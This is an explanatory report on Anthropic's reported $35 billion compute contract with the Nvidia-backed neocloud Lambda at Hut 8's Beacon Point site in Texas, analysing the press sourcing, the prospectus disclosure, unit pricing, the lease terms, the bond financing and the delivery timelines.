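# Anthropic's $35 billion cloud computing deal with Lambda

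## The deal and the four companies in it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, has a contract to buy about $35 billion of computing from Lambda, a much smaller cloud provider whose investors include Nvidia. The computing is to come from a data center in Nueces County, Texas, that the bitcoin miner Hut 8 is still building. Nvidia makes the chips and reportedly rents the building. The press reported the contract at the end of August 2026, and for ten weeks the only evidence for it came from unnamed sources. Anthropic then disclosed the contract in a stock-market filing in November, along with its right to cancel.

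### Who reported what

The Wall Street Journal first reported the deal on Monday 31 August, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters followed within hours, and CNA published a copy of the Reuters story, *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026), on Monday evening New York time. BIC Magazine also carried it. Reuters relied on one person, who spoke anonymously because the information was not public. That person gave the deal's value, the building's county and size (about 350 megawatts), and Hut 8 as the developer. Reuters credited the Journal for the identity of the tenant.

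Bloomberg's story is also dated 31 August. Turner's *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal* closely resembles Bloomberg's account and cites one person, who wanted anonymity because the discussions were private. In the Chinese version, 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), the same source places the project at Hut 8's site, while the information about Nvidia's lease comes from earlier media reports. AFP, the French news agency, published its story on 1 September, and eNCA ran it as *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026). AFP's own source said the deal runs for six years, a detail missing from the Reuters story. AFP relied on the Journal for the rest of the deal's structure.

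The agreement among four news organizations is weaker evidence than it looks because their sources may overlap. The three agencies each cited one unnamed person, who may have been the same person or someone who had already spoken to the Journal. The reports agree on the buyer, the seller and the price, which anyone close to the deal would know. Only the Journal reported the full route from Hut 8 through Nvidia to Lambda, although the Financial Times had by then named Nvidia as Hut 8's tenant.

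Turner reported that Anthropic declined to comment and that the other three companies did not respond. On 2 September, w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) still recorded no public comment from any of them. No one has published the signing date, but the agencies wrote on 31 August that Anthropic "has signed", so it signed on or before that day.

### What it means to rent compute

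Compute is the industry's word for processing capacity. Training a model uses compute, and so does generating each answer for a user. An AI company can buy its own chips and build a data center for them, or it can rent capacity from another firm. That firm owns, powers and cools the machines, replaces the ones that break, and gives the customer access over a network, often under a multi-year contract.

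Anthropic mostly rents its property and equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment of its own in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed leases totalling about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Lambda is a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nscale, a London company that agreed to a $45 billion contract with Anthropic a week before the Lambda news, is another. Most businesses that rent computing use Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose clouds also sell storage, databases and many other services. Neoclouds tend to be younger than these giants and have less capital, and they often rely on other companies' buildings and credit. This partly explains why the deal involves four companies, when a purchase from Amazon might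 involve two.

The size of the site is given in megawatts, a unit of electric power, rather than in chips. A new generation of chips arrives every year or two and does far more work per chip, so a chip count soon means little. Power capacity is harder to change, and the grid connection and cooling equipment limit how much hardware a building can run, whichever generation is inside. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) describes grid connections, land and power contracts as the scarcest inputs in the industry, considerably harder to get than chips. Bitcoin miners spent years collecting all three, which is why they keep appearing in AI deals. How much computing Anthropic gets from the site will also depend on which chips are installed.

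### The chain from building to customer

The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8’s Texas AI Data* gives the fullest account of the four companies' roles. Hut 8 builds the data center and leases the space to Nvidia. Lambda pays Nvidia for access to the space, installs Nvidia chips in it and sells the resulting computing to Anthropic.

Hut 8 trades on the Nasdaq and Toronto exchanges. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the company called itself an "energy infrastructure platform", with bitcoin mining and high-performance computing as two uses for its power. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) described it in May as a cryptocurrency miner that is shifting to AI data centers. Hut 8's campus in Nueces County is called Beacon Point.

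Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips and was the most valuable company in the world when the deal became public. It does not normally lease sites for other companies' computers, but it will hold a 15-year lease on this one, according to the summary of the Journal's story in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia also sells the chips and owns stakes in both Lambda and Anthropic.

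Lambda, based in San Jose, California, rents out access to AI hardware. It already had one very large customer, Microsoft, with which it agreed in 2025 to deploy tens of thousands of Nvidia processors. When news of the Anthropic deal broke, Lambda was in talks to raise up to $3 billion, less than a tenth of the contract's value. Press reports leave some doubt about who pays for the chips. The Energy Mag says Lambda is buying them from Nvidia, while Entrepreneur India writes of "Nvidia-purchased chips", which could mean that Nvidia pays. That phrase is probably just loose wording, but the difference would matter a great deal to Lambda's finances.

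Anthropic is the customer at the end of the chain. It sells access to Claude, including a programming tool called Claude Code, and competes mainly with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. The shares began trading on 19 November.

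The four companies are linked by different kinds of contract. Nvidia reportedly has a lease from Hut 8, which gives it the right to occupy a particular property for a set time in return for rent. Lambda's arrangement with Nvidia looks like a sublease, in which a tenant rents the property to another company but still owes the landlord the full rent if that company stops paying. Neither Lambda nor Nvidia has published the terms or the price. Anthropic has a service contract with Lambda, under which Anthropic pays for working computers and Lambda is responsible for finding the building, electricity and technicians to keep them working.

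Under the reported structure, if Lambda fails to deliver, Anthropic has a claim against Lambda but no tenancy at Beacon Point to fall back on. If Anthropic leaves when its six-year term ends, Nvidia still owes Hut 8 rent for the rest of the 15 years, and the companies have not disclosed who would bear the cost of the empty capacity. The Energy Mag also warns against adding the $35 billion to the $19.6 billion of rent that Hut 8 expects from Beacon Point, since the first sum pays for computing and the second for space.

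Press reports sometimes blur these distinctions. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, calls Anthropic's contract with Lambda a sublease of the data center. Later Chinese coverage more accurately calls it a server rental agreement. Accounting rules can treat a contract for the sole use of particular machines as a lease of those machines, even when the seller markets it as a cloud service. But renting servers does not make Anthropic a tenant of the building, and the Journal's account, as other outlets relay it, does not describe Anthropic as one.

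### Where the reports conflict

Nvidia almost certainly holds the lease on the Texas site, as nearly all the coverage reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) quotes a summary by the business site Quartz, which says Lambda landed the contract without having to find or lease the space independently. The Next Web instead reports that Lambda holds the lease and that Nvidia has a "separate arrangement" with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. But The Next Web had no source of its own. It cites the Journal and Reuters, and Reuters credits the Journal with reporting that Nvidia holds the lease.

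Hut 8's own statements support this. In May it described its tenant as a "high-investment-grade company", meaning one with a very low risk of default. A startup in the middle of a funding round probably wouldn't fit that description. In July Hut 8 announced that the same tenant had taken the other half of the campus, which left no space for anyone else to lease directly. The Next Web may have reported a sublease as a lease, because Lambda does need some right to be in the building.

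Reports disagree on the size of the deal. Reuters's source said about 350 megawatts, and Quartz credits Bloomberg with the same number, but 정, citing the Journal, gives 700. Hut 8 is building Beacon Point in two phases of 352 megawatts each, counting only the power that reaches the computers, so 350 is one phase and 700 is the whole campus. The smaller number is better supported, because a person with knowledge of the deal gave it specifically for Anthropic's share. It also fits the price. At 350 megawatts, $35 billion is about $100 million a megawatt, very close to the rate Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale for 460 megawatts in West Virginia, while at 700 megawatts it would be half that. My guess is therefore 350, though The Energy Mag notes that the reports don't settle whether Anthropic could later expand into the second phase.

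No company disclosed the length of the contract, and The Next Web wrote that "no term was disclosed". AFP's source said six years, and The Energy Mag gives the same figure. The Nscale contract is also reportedly six years long. Six years is a reasonable figure to use for the Lambda contract, though it comes from anonymous sources.

### What Anthropic has confirmed

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the filing that describes a company's finances to prospective shareholders. According to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), the amended version puts the Lambda contract at $34.9 billion, which rounds to the August figure. The filing confirms the contract's existence, seller and price, which had been reported from anonymous sources.

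The filing gives less support to the rest of the story. Neither 金融界 nor the analyst Nick Patience, who also wrote about the filing, mentions Nvidia's lease, the megawatts or the six years in connection with it. No public confirmation from Lambda, Nvidia or Hut 8 has surfaced. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the amended prospectus with everything that Anthropic's partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Only the relationships with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX were named on both sides.

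In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it can cancel the deal because Lambda missed a deadline, but that it has no present intention of doing so. It is unclear which deadline Lambda missed. 金融界 writes that Lambda failed to complete the data center in time, while Patience writes that it missed a "lease deadline". Patience's version fits the known facts better. Lambda is not the builder, and Hut 8 did not plan to bring grid power to the site until the first quarter of 2027, so it would have been strange to agree to a completion date before November 2026. If the deadline did concern a lease, then Lambda had not secured its place in the building by the date it had promised Anthropic, and the chain that the Journal described in August was still incomplete.

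## What $35 billion buys

The $35 billion is the total Anthropic expects to pay Lambda over the contract's term. Little or none of it can have been paid yet. Beacon Point is not due to have grid power before 2027, so any payment by late 2026 would have to be an advance, and the press reports don't mention one. Spread evenly over six years, the contract comes to about $5.8 billion a year.

Contract value counts a dollar due in 2032 the same as a dollar due next year, which makes long contracts look more valuable than they are. At an illustrative discount rate of 8% a year, $35 billion paid evenly over six years would be worth about $28 billion on the day the service starts.

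A contract's total value is also a poor guide to what the supplier earns now. A cloud company can announce the full value when it signs, but it records revenue only as it delivers the service. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, reports that Nscale, another of Anthropic's neocloud suppliers, had revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and an Anthropic contract worth $44.6 billion. Averaged over its term, that contract would bring in about 26 times as much per year as Nscale was earning at its first-half pace. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* adds that Nscale had not disclosed how much of its contract book depended on construction milestones or other conditions. Lambda likewise can't record revenue from Beacon Point under its Anthropic contract until the machines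 there are running.

Nor is $35 billion the cost of the building. Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion to build the first phase.

### Why the two headline sums don't add up

Adding the $35 billion to the $19.6 billion of rent that Hut 8 expects, and calling Beacon Point a $55 billion project, would count some of the money twice. Part of what Anthropic pays Lambda probably reaches Hut 8 as rent, by way of Nvidia.

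Hut 8's figure covers both phases over 15 years, while Anthropic's covers about one phase over six. Hut 8 (2026) values each lease at $9.8 billion, with rent rising 3% a year, or about $3.4 billion for one phase over the first six years. If Lambda pays Nvidia the same rent that Nvidia pays Hut 8, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's $35 billion would go toward renting the building. But Nvidia could be charging Lambda more or less than it pays Hut 8.

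### The price of a megawatt

Dividing the price by the capacity and the term gives a figure that can be compared across contracts of different sizes. At 350 megawatts, $5.8 billion a year is about $16.7 million per megawatt per year. With the prospectus figure of $34.9 billion and Hut 8's exact phase size of 352 megawatts, it is $16.5 million.

Nscale's price is almost the same as Lambda's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*, reports $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, or $16.3 million per megawatt per year. Using Nscale's own figure of $44.6 billion lowers that to $16.2 million. The two suppliers' prices differ by about 2%, which could easily be due to rounding, since both capacities are round numbers.

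Peterson (2026) puts both deals at roughly $16 million in *Anthropic*, a note for the investment research firm 22V Research. This suggests the arithmetic is right but adds little evidence about the price, because the note came out four days after the Lambda news and probably uses the same press figures.

Peterson also estimates that a powered shell, meaning a building with electricity but no computers, costs about $2 million per megawatt per year. So around seven-eighths of Anthropic's price would cover chips, networking, staff, perhaps electricity, and any profit for Lambda. This may be why two quite different sites cost the same. Nscale's campus in West Virginia will generate its own power and Beacon Point will take power from the grid, but both suppliers have to buy their chips from Nvidia. However, Nscale may not measure its 460 megawatts the same way as Hut 8, which counts only the power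 available to the computers.

### How many chips 350 megawatts can run

No company has said which chips Lambda will install, but the best evidence, the building's design, suggests Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Hut 8 is building both phases to Nvidia's DSX reference architecture, a standard plan for an AI data center, and says that redesigning the first hall to this plan fitted 57% more IT capacity onto the same land and grid connection. Nvidia calls the current version of the plan Vera Rubin DSX, after the chips it planned to start shipping in the second half of 2026. Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* lists Lambda among the clouds that will offer Vera Rubin, and Peterson describes the Lambda contract as a Vera Rubin deal. The timing also fits, because the next version, Rubin Ultra, is not due until the second half of 2027, after the first phase is supposed to have power.

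The main Vera Rubin product is a rack, a cabinet of linked machines, that holds 72 Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI computation). Philpot says the rack draws about 190 kilowatts on a low power setting and 230 on a high one. If Lambda used all 350 megawatts for these racks, it could run about 110,000 GPUs at the high setting or 133,000 at the low one.

Both counts are too high, because GPUs can't work without other equipment. In Nvidia's standard group of 40 racks, only 16 hold Rubin GPUs. The rest contain storage, network switches and other processors. The server maker Supermicro sells a smaller package with the same number of GPUs, and its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for each package of 1,152. Seventy packages would fit into 350 megawatts, or about 81,000 GPUs. This count could be too low, because the 16 GPU racks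 would draw only about 3.6 of the 5 megawatts and some of the rest may be for cooling, which Hut 8 leaves out of its IT capacity.

Nvidia also says that running the racks at lower power can fit up to 30% more GPUs into the same power budget. The full 30% increase would raise the total in Supermicro's package to about 105,000.

Nscale's plans provide a rough check. According to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*, Nscale originally intended to install around 430,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in 1.35 gigawatts at the West Virginia site. At the same density, Beacon Point would hold 111,000. But Nscale's numbers imply 226 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, almost exactly the high-power rating of one rack. The GPU count appears to come from dividing the campus's power by that rating, which leaves no power for storage or networking. A fair range for Beacon Point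 is therefore 80,000 to 110,000 GPUs, and the lower half seems more likely.

### The price of a chip-hour

Cloud providers usually quote prices per GPU-hour, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour. The contract's price per GPU-hour is $5.8 billion a year divided by the number of GPUs and by 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

| Use of the 350 megawatts | Rubin GPUs | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
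| Supermicro's 5-megawatt sets | 81,000 | $8.26 |
| The same sets with 30% more GPUs at lower power | 105,000 | $6.35 |
| GPU racks only, high power setting | 110,000 | $6.08 |
| GPU racks only, low power setting | 133,000 | $5.02 |

Anthropic is paying somewhere between $6 and $8.30, excluding the last row, which allows no power for supporting equipment and assumes the low setting throughout.

The rental market for Rubin is still too small to offer much comparison. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, wrote in November that it and other neoclouds would take only pre-orders for Vera Rubin into 2027. The nearest comparison is Blackwell, the previous generation. Akash Network gives median on-demand prices for August 2026 of $7.98 an hour for the B300, the later Blackwell chip, and $6.22 for the B200. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can leave at any time. The largest clouds charged more;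 IntuitionLabs found on-demand rates of roughly $6.88 to $14.24 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in September.

Anthropic will pay about as much per hour for a Rubin as a casual customer now pays for a Blackwell. That sounds like a good price, since the manufacturer's peak speeds, which Philpot lists, make a Rubin 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell in training and five times as fast in inference (running a finished model). With the full training gain, Anthropic would pay around $1.70 to $2.40 for the work a Blackwell does in an hour, but real workloads rarely get the whole gain.

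On-demand prices are also a generous benchmark, because a customer that commits to six years and tens of thousands of chips should expect a large discount. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for each rental term, from on-demand up to five years. One of Lambda's long contracts may be a better comparison. Sacra reports that Nvidia agreed to rent about 10,000 chips back from Lambda for $1.3 billion over four years, which is $3.71 per chip-hour. Those chips are presumably older than Rubin, in which case Anthropic is paying about twice as much per chip for one that is several times faster. That still looks reasonable, but less of a bargain than the on-demand comparison suggests.

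The buyer of a whole site usually also pays for idle time, whereas an on-demand customer can stop paying when it has no work to run. Peterson's revenue model for Anthropic assumes 60% utilization. At that level, each hour of actual use would cost Anthropic about $10 to $14, more than the median on-demand price of a B300.

The building's design and the delivery dates suggest that the chips are Rubins, but the price could also fit Blackwells. Converge Digest reports a design for the older GB300 racks, which also hold 72 GPUs and use up to 142 kilowatts each. If all the site's power went to those racks and none to supporting equipment, it could run about 177,000 chips at $3.75 per chip per hour, a plausible long-term price for a Blackwell.

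### What would change the figure

All of these estimates assume that Anthropic gets the full 350 megawatts for the full six years, but large data centers usually open one hall at a time. If capacity rose steadily from zero over the first year while the total price and end date stayed the same, Anthropic would get the equivalent of 5.5 years at full capacity, and the price per megawatt-year would rise by 9% to $18.2 million. A two-year ramp would raise it to $20 million.

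A contract can protect the buyer from a slow start. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that provides for a "reduced fee" in the first two months, while capacity is still growing. If Lambda's contract has a similar clause, a slow start would lower Anthropic's early bills but barely change the unit price.

The effective price also depends on when the six years start. If Anthropic's term and payments both begin on delivery, a delay postpones the payments without raising the price per hour. If the term began at signing and the $35 billion is fixed, a one-year delay leaves five years of service at $7 billion a year, which is again $20 million per megawatt. A start on delivery is more likely, because few customers would agree to pay the full price for a shorter service. None of the companies has published the relevant clause.

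Electricity would add little to the price, even if Lambda billed Anthropic for it separately. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, running 352 megawatts of computers around the clock would cost about $154 million a year. If the site drew the full 500 megawatts that Hut 8 has set aside for each phase, to cover cooling and losses as well, the bill would be about $219 million. That would add less than 4% to the $5.8 billion, or 16 to 31 cents per GPU-hour across the range of chip counts.

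Replacing the chips partway through could matter much more. Nvidia has released a new generation or a major upgrade every year since 2024, so a Rubin installed in 2027 will be old by 2033. The contract price of an H100, a chip two generations older than Rubin, fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs. If Rubin prices fell at a similar rate, a flat $6 to $8 would be well above the market by the middle of Anthropic's term. A right to newer chips at the same price, which press accounts of the deal do not mention, would make the contract considerably more valuable to Anthropic and more expensive for Lambda to fulfil.

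## The 15-year leases on the building

Rent is a small part of what Anthropic's computing will cost, but its terms are much clearer than those of the other costs because Hut 8 announces its leases to shareholders. It announced the first Beacon Point lease on 6 May 2026 and the second on 20 July. Each gives the same unnamed tenant, reportedly Nvidia, 352 megawatts of IT capacity for 15 years at a total rent of $9.8 billion. The rent rises by 3% a year, and the tenant can extend each lease by five years up to three times. Hut 8 says the second lease has "substantially the same terms" as the first, so calculations for one should apply to the other.

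### Rent and net operating income

Both are triple-net leases, so the tenant pays taxes, insurance and running costs on top of the rent. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* (2026) points out that this protects the landlord from swings in operating costs. That protection is worth more for a data center than for an office building, because the computers run day and night and electricity prices can change a lot in 15 years.

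Hut 8 also reports the leases by their net operating income (NOI), which is what a building earns before its owner's overheads and debts. In its May announcement, Hut 8 (2026) defines expected NOI as the revenue from a lease minus any operating expenses of the property that the tenant does not reimburse. A triple-net tenant covers nearly all of those expenses, so Hut 8 expects NOI of $9.8 billion over the 15 years, the same as the rent.

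NOI is well above profit because it excludes Hut 8's administrative costs, the depreciation of the building and the interest on the money borrowed to build it. Hut 8 also warns that it may have to pay property expenses it does not yet know about. An NOI equal to the full rent is therefore the best case, and any repair or dispute that the tenant refuses to pay for would lower it.

### The rent year by year

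Hut 8 gives the total rent and the rate of increase but no yearly schedule, which can be calculated from those two numbers. If the first year's rent is R and the rent rises 3% a year, the rent in year fifteen is 1.03¹⁴ × R, and the total over fifteen years is about 18.6 × R. Dividing $9.8 billion by 18.6 gives a first-year rent of about $527 million.

| Year of the lease | Rent for one lease | Rent per megawatt of IT capacity |
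|---|---|---|
| 1 | $527 million | $1.50 million |
| 6 | $611 million | $1.74 million |
| 10 | $687 million | $1.95 million |
| 15 | $797 million | $2.26 million |
| 30, if the tenant renews three times | $1,242 million | $3.53 million |

The schedule assumes that the tenant starts paying for all 352 megawatts on the same day. The first phase has six data halls, and if they open one after another, first-year rent will be lower than the schedule shows.

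Hut 8 says it expects an average of $655 million a year from each lease "upon stabilization", meaning once the building is finished and the tenant is paying in full. On this schedule, the rent starts about 20% below that average and does not pass $655 million until year nine.

The average is about $1.9 million per megawatt per year, roughly a ninth of the $16.7 million that Anthropic pays for a megawatt of working computers. Peterson's estimate of $2 million for a powered shell was close but slightly high.

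The rent per megawatt appears to be about the same as at River Bend, Hut 8's first AI campus. River Bend has 245 megawatts of IT capacity, and Hut 8's portfolio totals imply a 15-year rent of about $7 billion there, or $1.9 million per megawatt per year.

A newer Hut 8 lease is more expensive per megawatt. secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026) summarizes a 1 December filing in which Hut 8 disclosed a lease of about 200 megawatts to an unnamed developer of advanced AI models. That figure is utility capacity, the power the grid can deliver to the whole site, so it should be compared with the 500 megawatts of utility capacity behind each Beacon Point lease. With the same 3% annual increase, the new tenant would pay about $1.5 million per megawatt in the first year, compared with $1.05 million at Beacon Point.

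The new tenant is probably paying more partly because the site will be ready sooner. It already has power, and Hut 8 aims to finish the building work there in the second quarter of 2027. The new tenant may also have weaker credit than Nvidia, or rents may have risen since May. In any case, the Beacon Point tenant seems to have got a good price for its power.

According to the December filing, Hut 8's AI leases total $35.4 billion. Beacon Point accounts for $19.6 billion of that, so more than half of Hut 8's contracted AI rent depends on one tenant. The similarity between the $35.4 billion total and the $35 billion Lambda contract is a coincidence.

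### Where the $50 billion figure comes from

The base rent for the two 15-year Beacon Point leases totals $19.6 billion. Some headlines put their value at $50 billion, but the total reaches $50.2 billion only if the tenant uses all three renewal options on both leases, extending them to 30 years. More than 60% of that $50.2 billion would come from the second 15 years.

If the rent in the schedule above keeps rising by 3% a year for 30 years, one lease brings in $25.1 billion, exactly the maximum Hut 8 gives. Hut 8 therefore appears to assume that the rent will keep rising at the same rate through the renewals, with no adjustment to market rents in the 2040s.

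An option on those terms favors the tenant. If similar buildings cost more by then, the tenant can renew at the agreed rent, and if they cost less, it can leave or negotiate by threatening to leave. Hut 8 would collect the full $50.2 billion only if its tenant still wanted a 30-year-old data center at $3.5 million per megawatt. That may not be a high rent by 2057, but nobody knows whether a building designed for the chips of 2027 will still be useful.

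The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* rightly calls the $50 billion a maximum, but overstates the $19.6 billion by saying Hut 8 has "actually banked" it. A tenant has promised to pay Hut 8 that amount over 15 years for halls the company has not finished building.

### Identifying the tenant

Hut 8 declined to name the tenant in May, Bloomberg Law reported at the time. Hut 8's announcement named Nvidia only as the "technology partner" whose design the building would follow.

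A month later, when Hut 8 sold bonds to pay for the first phase, it described the tenant as a company rated AA− or higher. AA− is the fourth-highest grade on the scale that S&P and Fitch use, and few technology companies have it. This description ruled out Lambda and every other neocloud, but it fitted Microsoft and Alphabet as well as Nvidia.

On 28 July the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the deal, named Nvidia as the company behind the lease. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Rajan and Mukherjee (2026) write in *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* that Hut 8 did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours. Nvidia said in a statement that it was "working with ecosystem partners" to build efficient AI infrastructure faster, but neither confirmed nor denied the lease.

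The Financial Times also reported that Nvidia could sublease the property to neoclouds that buy its chips. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lambda would be the one to use it.

On an earnings call on 11 August, two weeks after the Financial Times story, Hut 8 (2026) still did not name the tenant and spoke of "investment-grade anchored counterparties". The Next Web suggests that the lease probably requires confidentiality, since large technology companies often insist on it and a landlord would normally be glad to advertise such a tenant. Neither company appears to have confirmed the name since.

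The evidence for the identification is still strong. It comes from five sources, whereas each news agency had only one for the Lambda contract, and Nvidia did not deny the story when it easily could have. The credit rating and the Nvidia-designed building are also consistent with the identification.

Hut 8's announcements say the tenant will deploy the computing equipment, but The Energy Mag reports that Lambda will install it. Hut 8 may have described the tenant's plans before it knew of any sublease, or counted a subtenant's machines as the tenant's. Its wording is therefore at most weak evidence that Nvidia is paying for the chips.

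### Borrowing against the lease

The tenant's identity matters to Hut 8 because the lease allowed it to borrow the cost of the building cheaply. On 9 June, five weeks after announcing the first lease, Hut 8 (2026) completed the sale of $4.25 billion of notes, a form of bond. They pay 6.129% interest and, according to Converge Digest's *Hut 8 Secures $4.25B Investment-Grade Financing for 352 MW Campus*, fall due on 30 November 2042.

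The borrower is Beacon Point DC LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of Hut 8. The notes are non-recourse, so the lenders depend on the building and its tenant's rent for repayment. If the project fails, they can claim its assets but cannot pursue Hut 8 for the rest of the debt. The money pays for the six halls of phase 1 and an electrical substation. It also funds reserves for debt payments. At 6.129%, interest on the full amount is about $260 million a year, and it began more than a year before the first hall is due to open.

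Hut 8 will repay the principal in stages before the notes mature, so it will not need to find a large sum or a new lender in 2042. The first hall is due in the third quarter of 2027, and a 15-year term starting then would end in the third quarter of 2042, close to when the notes mature. The lenders therefore seem to have relied only on the base term, not on the renewals counted in the $50 billion headline figure.

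Hut 8's announcement does not include a repayment schedule, but as a rough guide, equal payments over 15 years would come to about $441 million a year. The first year's rent of $527 million would exceed that by $86 million, and the margin would grow to about $356 million by year fifteen. Hut 8 would have to pay its own overheads out of that margin, and a long delay in the first years could use up much of it.

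The rating agency Moody's gave the notes a Baa2, the second-lowest investment-grade rating. That is five notches below the AA− that Hut 8 gives as the tenant's minimum. The most likely reason is construction risk, because even the most reliable tenant does not normally pay rent on an unfinished building. On the August call, Hut 8's head of investor relations said that the company had not yet delivered projects of this size on such a timeline. Asher Genoot, the chief executive, answered that Hut 8 had repeatedly brought power to industrial-scale sites. Those sites were for bitcoin mining, which needs much simpler buildings.

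It is hard to measure how much the tenant's credit lowered Hut 8's interest rate. 钟 (2026), in *500亿美元得州数据中心神秘租户身份揭晓*, puts the rate only about one percentage point above that on Nvidia's own 30-year bonds. This comparison somewhat understates the gap, because lenders usually want a higher rate for 30 years than for 16, and Hut 8 will repay part of its debt well before 16 years.

钟 also cites an estimate by bankers that a big technology company's guarantee roughly halves a data center's financing costs. If that means half the interest rate, Hut 8 would have paid a little over 12% without such a tenant. Equal yearly payments on the same debt would be about $633 million, more than the rent in each of the first seven years. Hut 8 could not have borrowed $4.25 billion against this lease on those terms. The estimate is second-hand and very rough, but even a smaller effect would matter in a project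 with a first-year margin of $86 million.

Hut 8's earlier bond is a closer comparison. *Hut 8* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company borrowed $3.25 billion for River Bend in the spring at 6.192%. S&P and Fitch rated those notes BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Hut 8 emphasizes the improvement at Beacon Point, where the rating is one notch higher and the spread (the extra interest over US government bonds) is 0.2 percentage points lower. On $4.25 billion, the smaller spread saves about $8.5 million a year. The two bonds still have nearly the same interest rate because government bond yields rose between the two sales.

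The one-notch difference is weak evidence that lenders thought Beacon Point was safer, because different agencies rated the two projects. Hut 8 calls the Beacon Point notes the largest and highest-rated investment-grade bond for building a data center with a single sponsor. The first bond of that kind, for River Bend, had been issued only weeks earlier, so there were very few others to compare.

Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8 on both note sales, says that the River Bend notes covered 95% of that project's cost. Hut 8 used some of the money to recover about $184 million it had already put into the project. It does not list a similar refund among the uses of the Beacon Point notes, but it expects to finance that project without issuing new shares. Milbank describes each sale as both "investment-grade" and "high yield", although "high yield" normally means debt rated below investment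 grade. The ratings support the "investment-grade" description.

Hut 8 does not appear to have sold any bonds for phase 2 by early December, more than four months after it announced the second lease. By July, it had begun preparing the site and bought the equipment that takes longest to arrive. In its third-quarter results, published on 4 November, Hut 8 (2026) mentions an expansion of its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning money it can raise without issuing shares, and some of that could be for phase 2.

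The delay alone is not alarming, because the first hall of phase 2 is not due until the second quarter of 2028 and the phase 1 notes already fund the substation. Anthropic's reported 350 megawatts would also fit in the first phase.

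## Power, capacity and start dates

Grid power should reach Beacon Point early in 2027, but Anthropic is unlikely to get any computing capacity there until late that year. Hut 8 first has to finish the building, and Lambda then has to install and test the machines.

### From grid power to usable computing

Energization, when grid power first reaches a site, comes early because contractors need electricity to test the transformers, pumps and backup systems. In July, Hut 8 said energization was still on schedule for the first quarter of 2027, two quarters before the first hall is due.

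A newly delivered hall has working power and cooling but no computers. Lambda would then bring in the racks, connect them to the cooling pipes and the network, and run them under heavy load to find faulty parts. No company has said how long this will take. The three months allowed in the last row of the table are an assumption.

| Milestone | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
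| Energization | Q1 2027 | No separate date | AEP Texas (the local grid company) and Hut 8 |
| First data hall delivered | Q3 2027 | Q2 2028 | Hut 8 |
| Chips installed and tested | No public date | No public date | Lambda |
| First usable computing | Q4 2027 | Q3 2028 | Lambda |

If phase 1's six halls are equal in size, the first would give Anthropic only about 59 of the 352 megawatts. No delivery dates for the other five are public. Hut 8 would finish phase 1 by about April 2028 if it delivered one hall every six weeks, or at the end of that year if it delivered one a quarter.

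Verma and Mohanty (2026), in *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection*, report that the consensus among stock analysts is for the division that will collect the data center rents to have revenue of $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. At average rents, phase 1 and Hut 8's Louisiana project would together bring in about $1.1 billion in a full year, so the 2028 forecast is hard to reach unless most of phase 1 is open for most of that year.

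No change to the schedule has been reported since. Hut 8 said in its summary of third-quarter results, published on 4 November, that its contracted projects are advancing toward delivery, and it mentioned no delay. According to secwatch.observer, the company's 1 December filing gives a total of about 1,530 megawatts of utility capacity. That equals July's 1,330 megawatts plus the 200 from the new lease, so Beacon Point has not shrunk either. But this is weak evidence that the work is on time, because companies seldom announce a delay before they have to.

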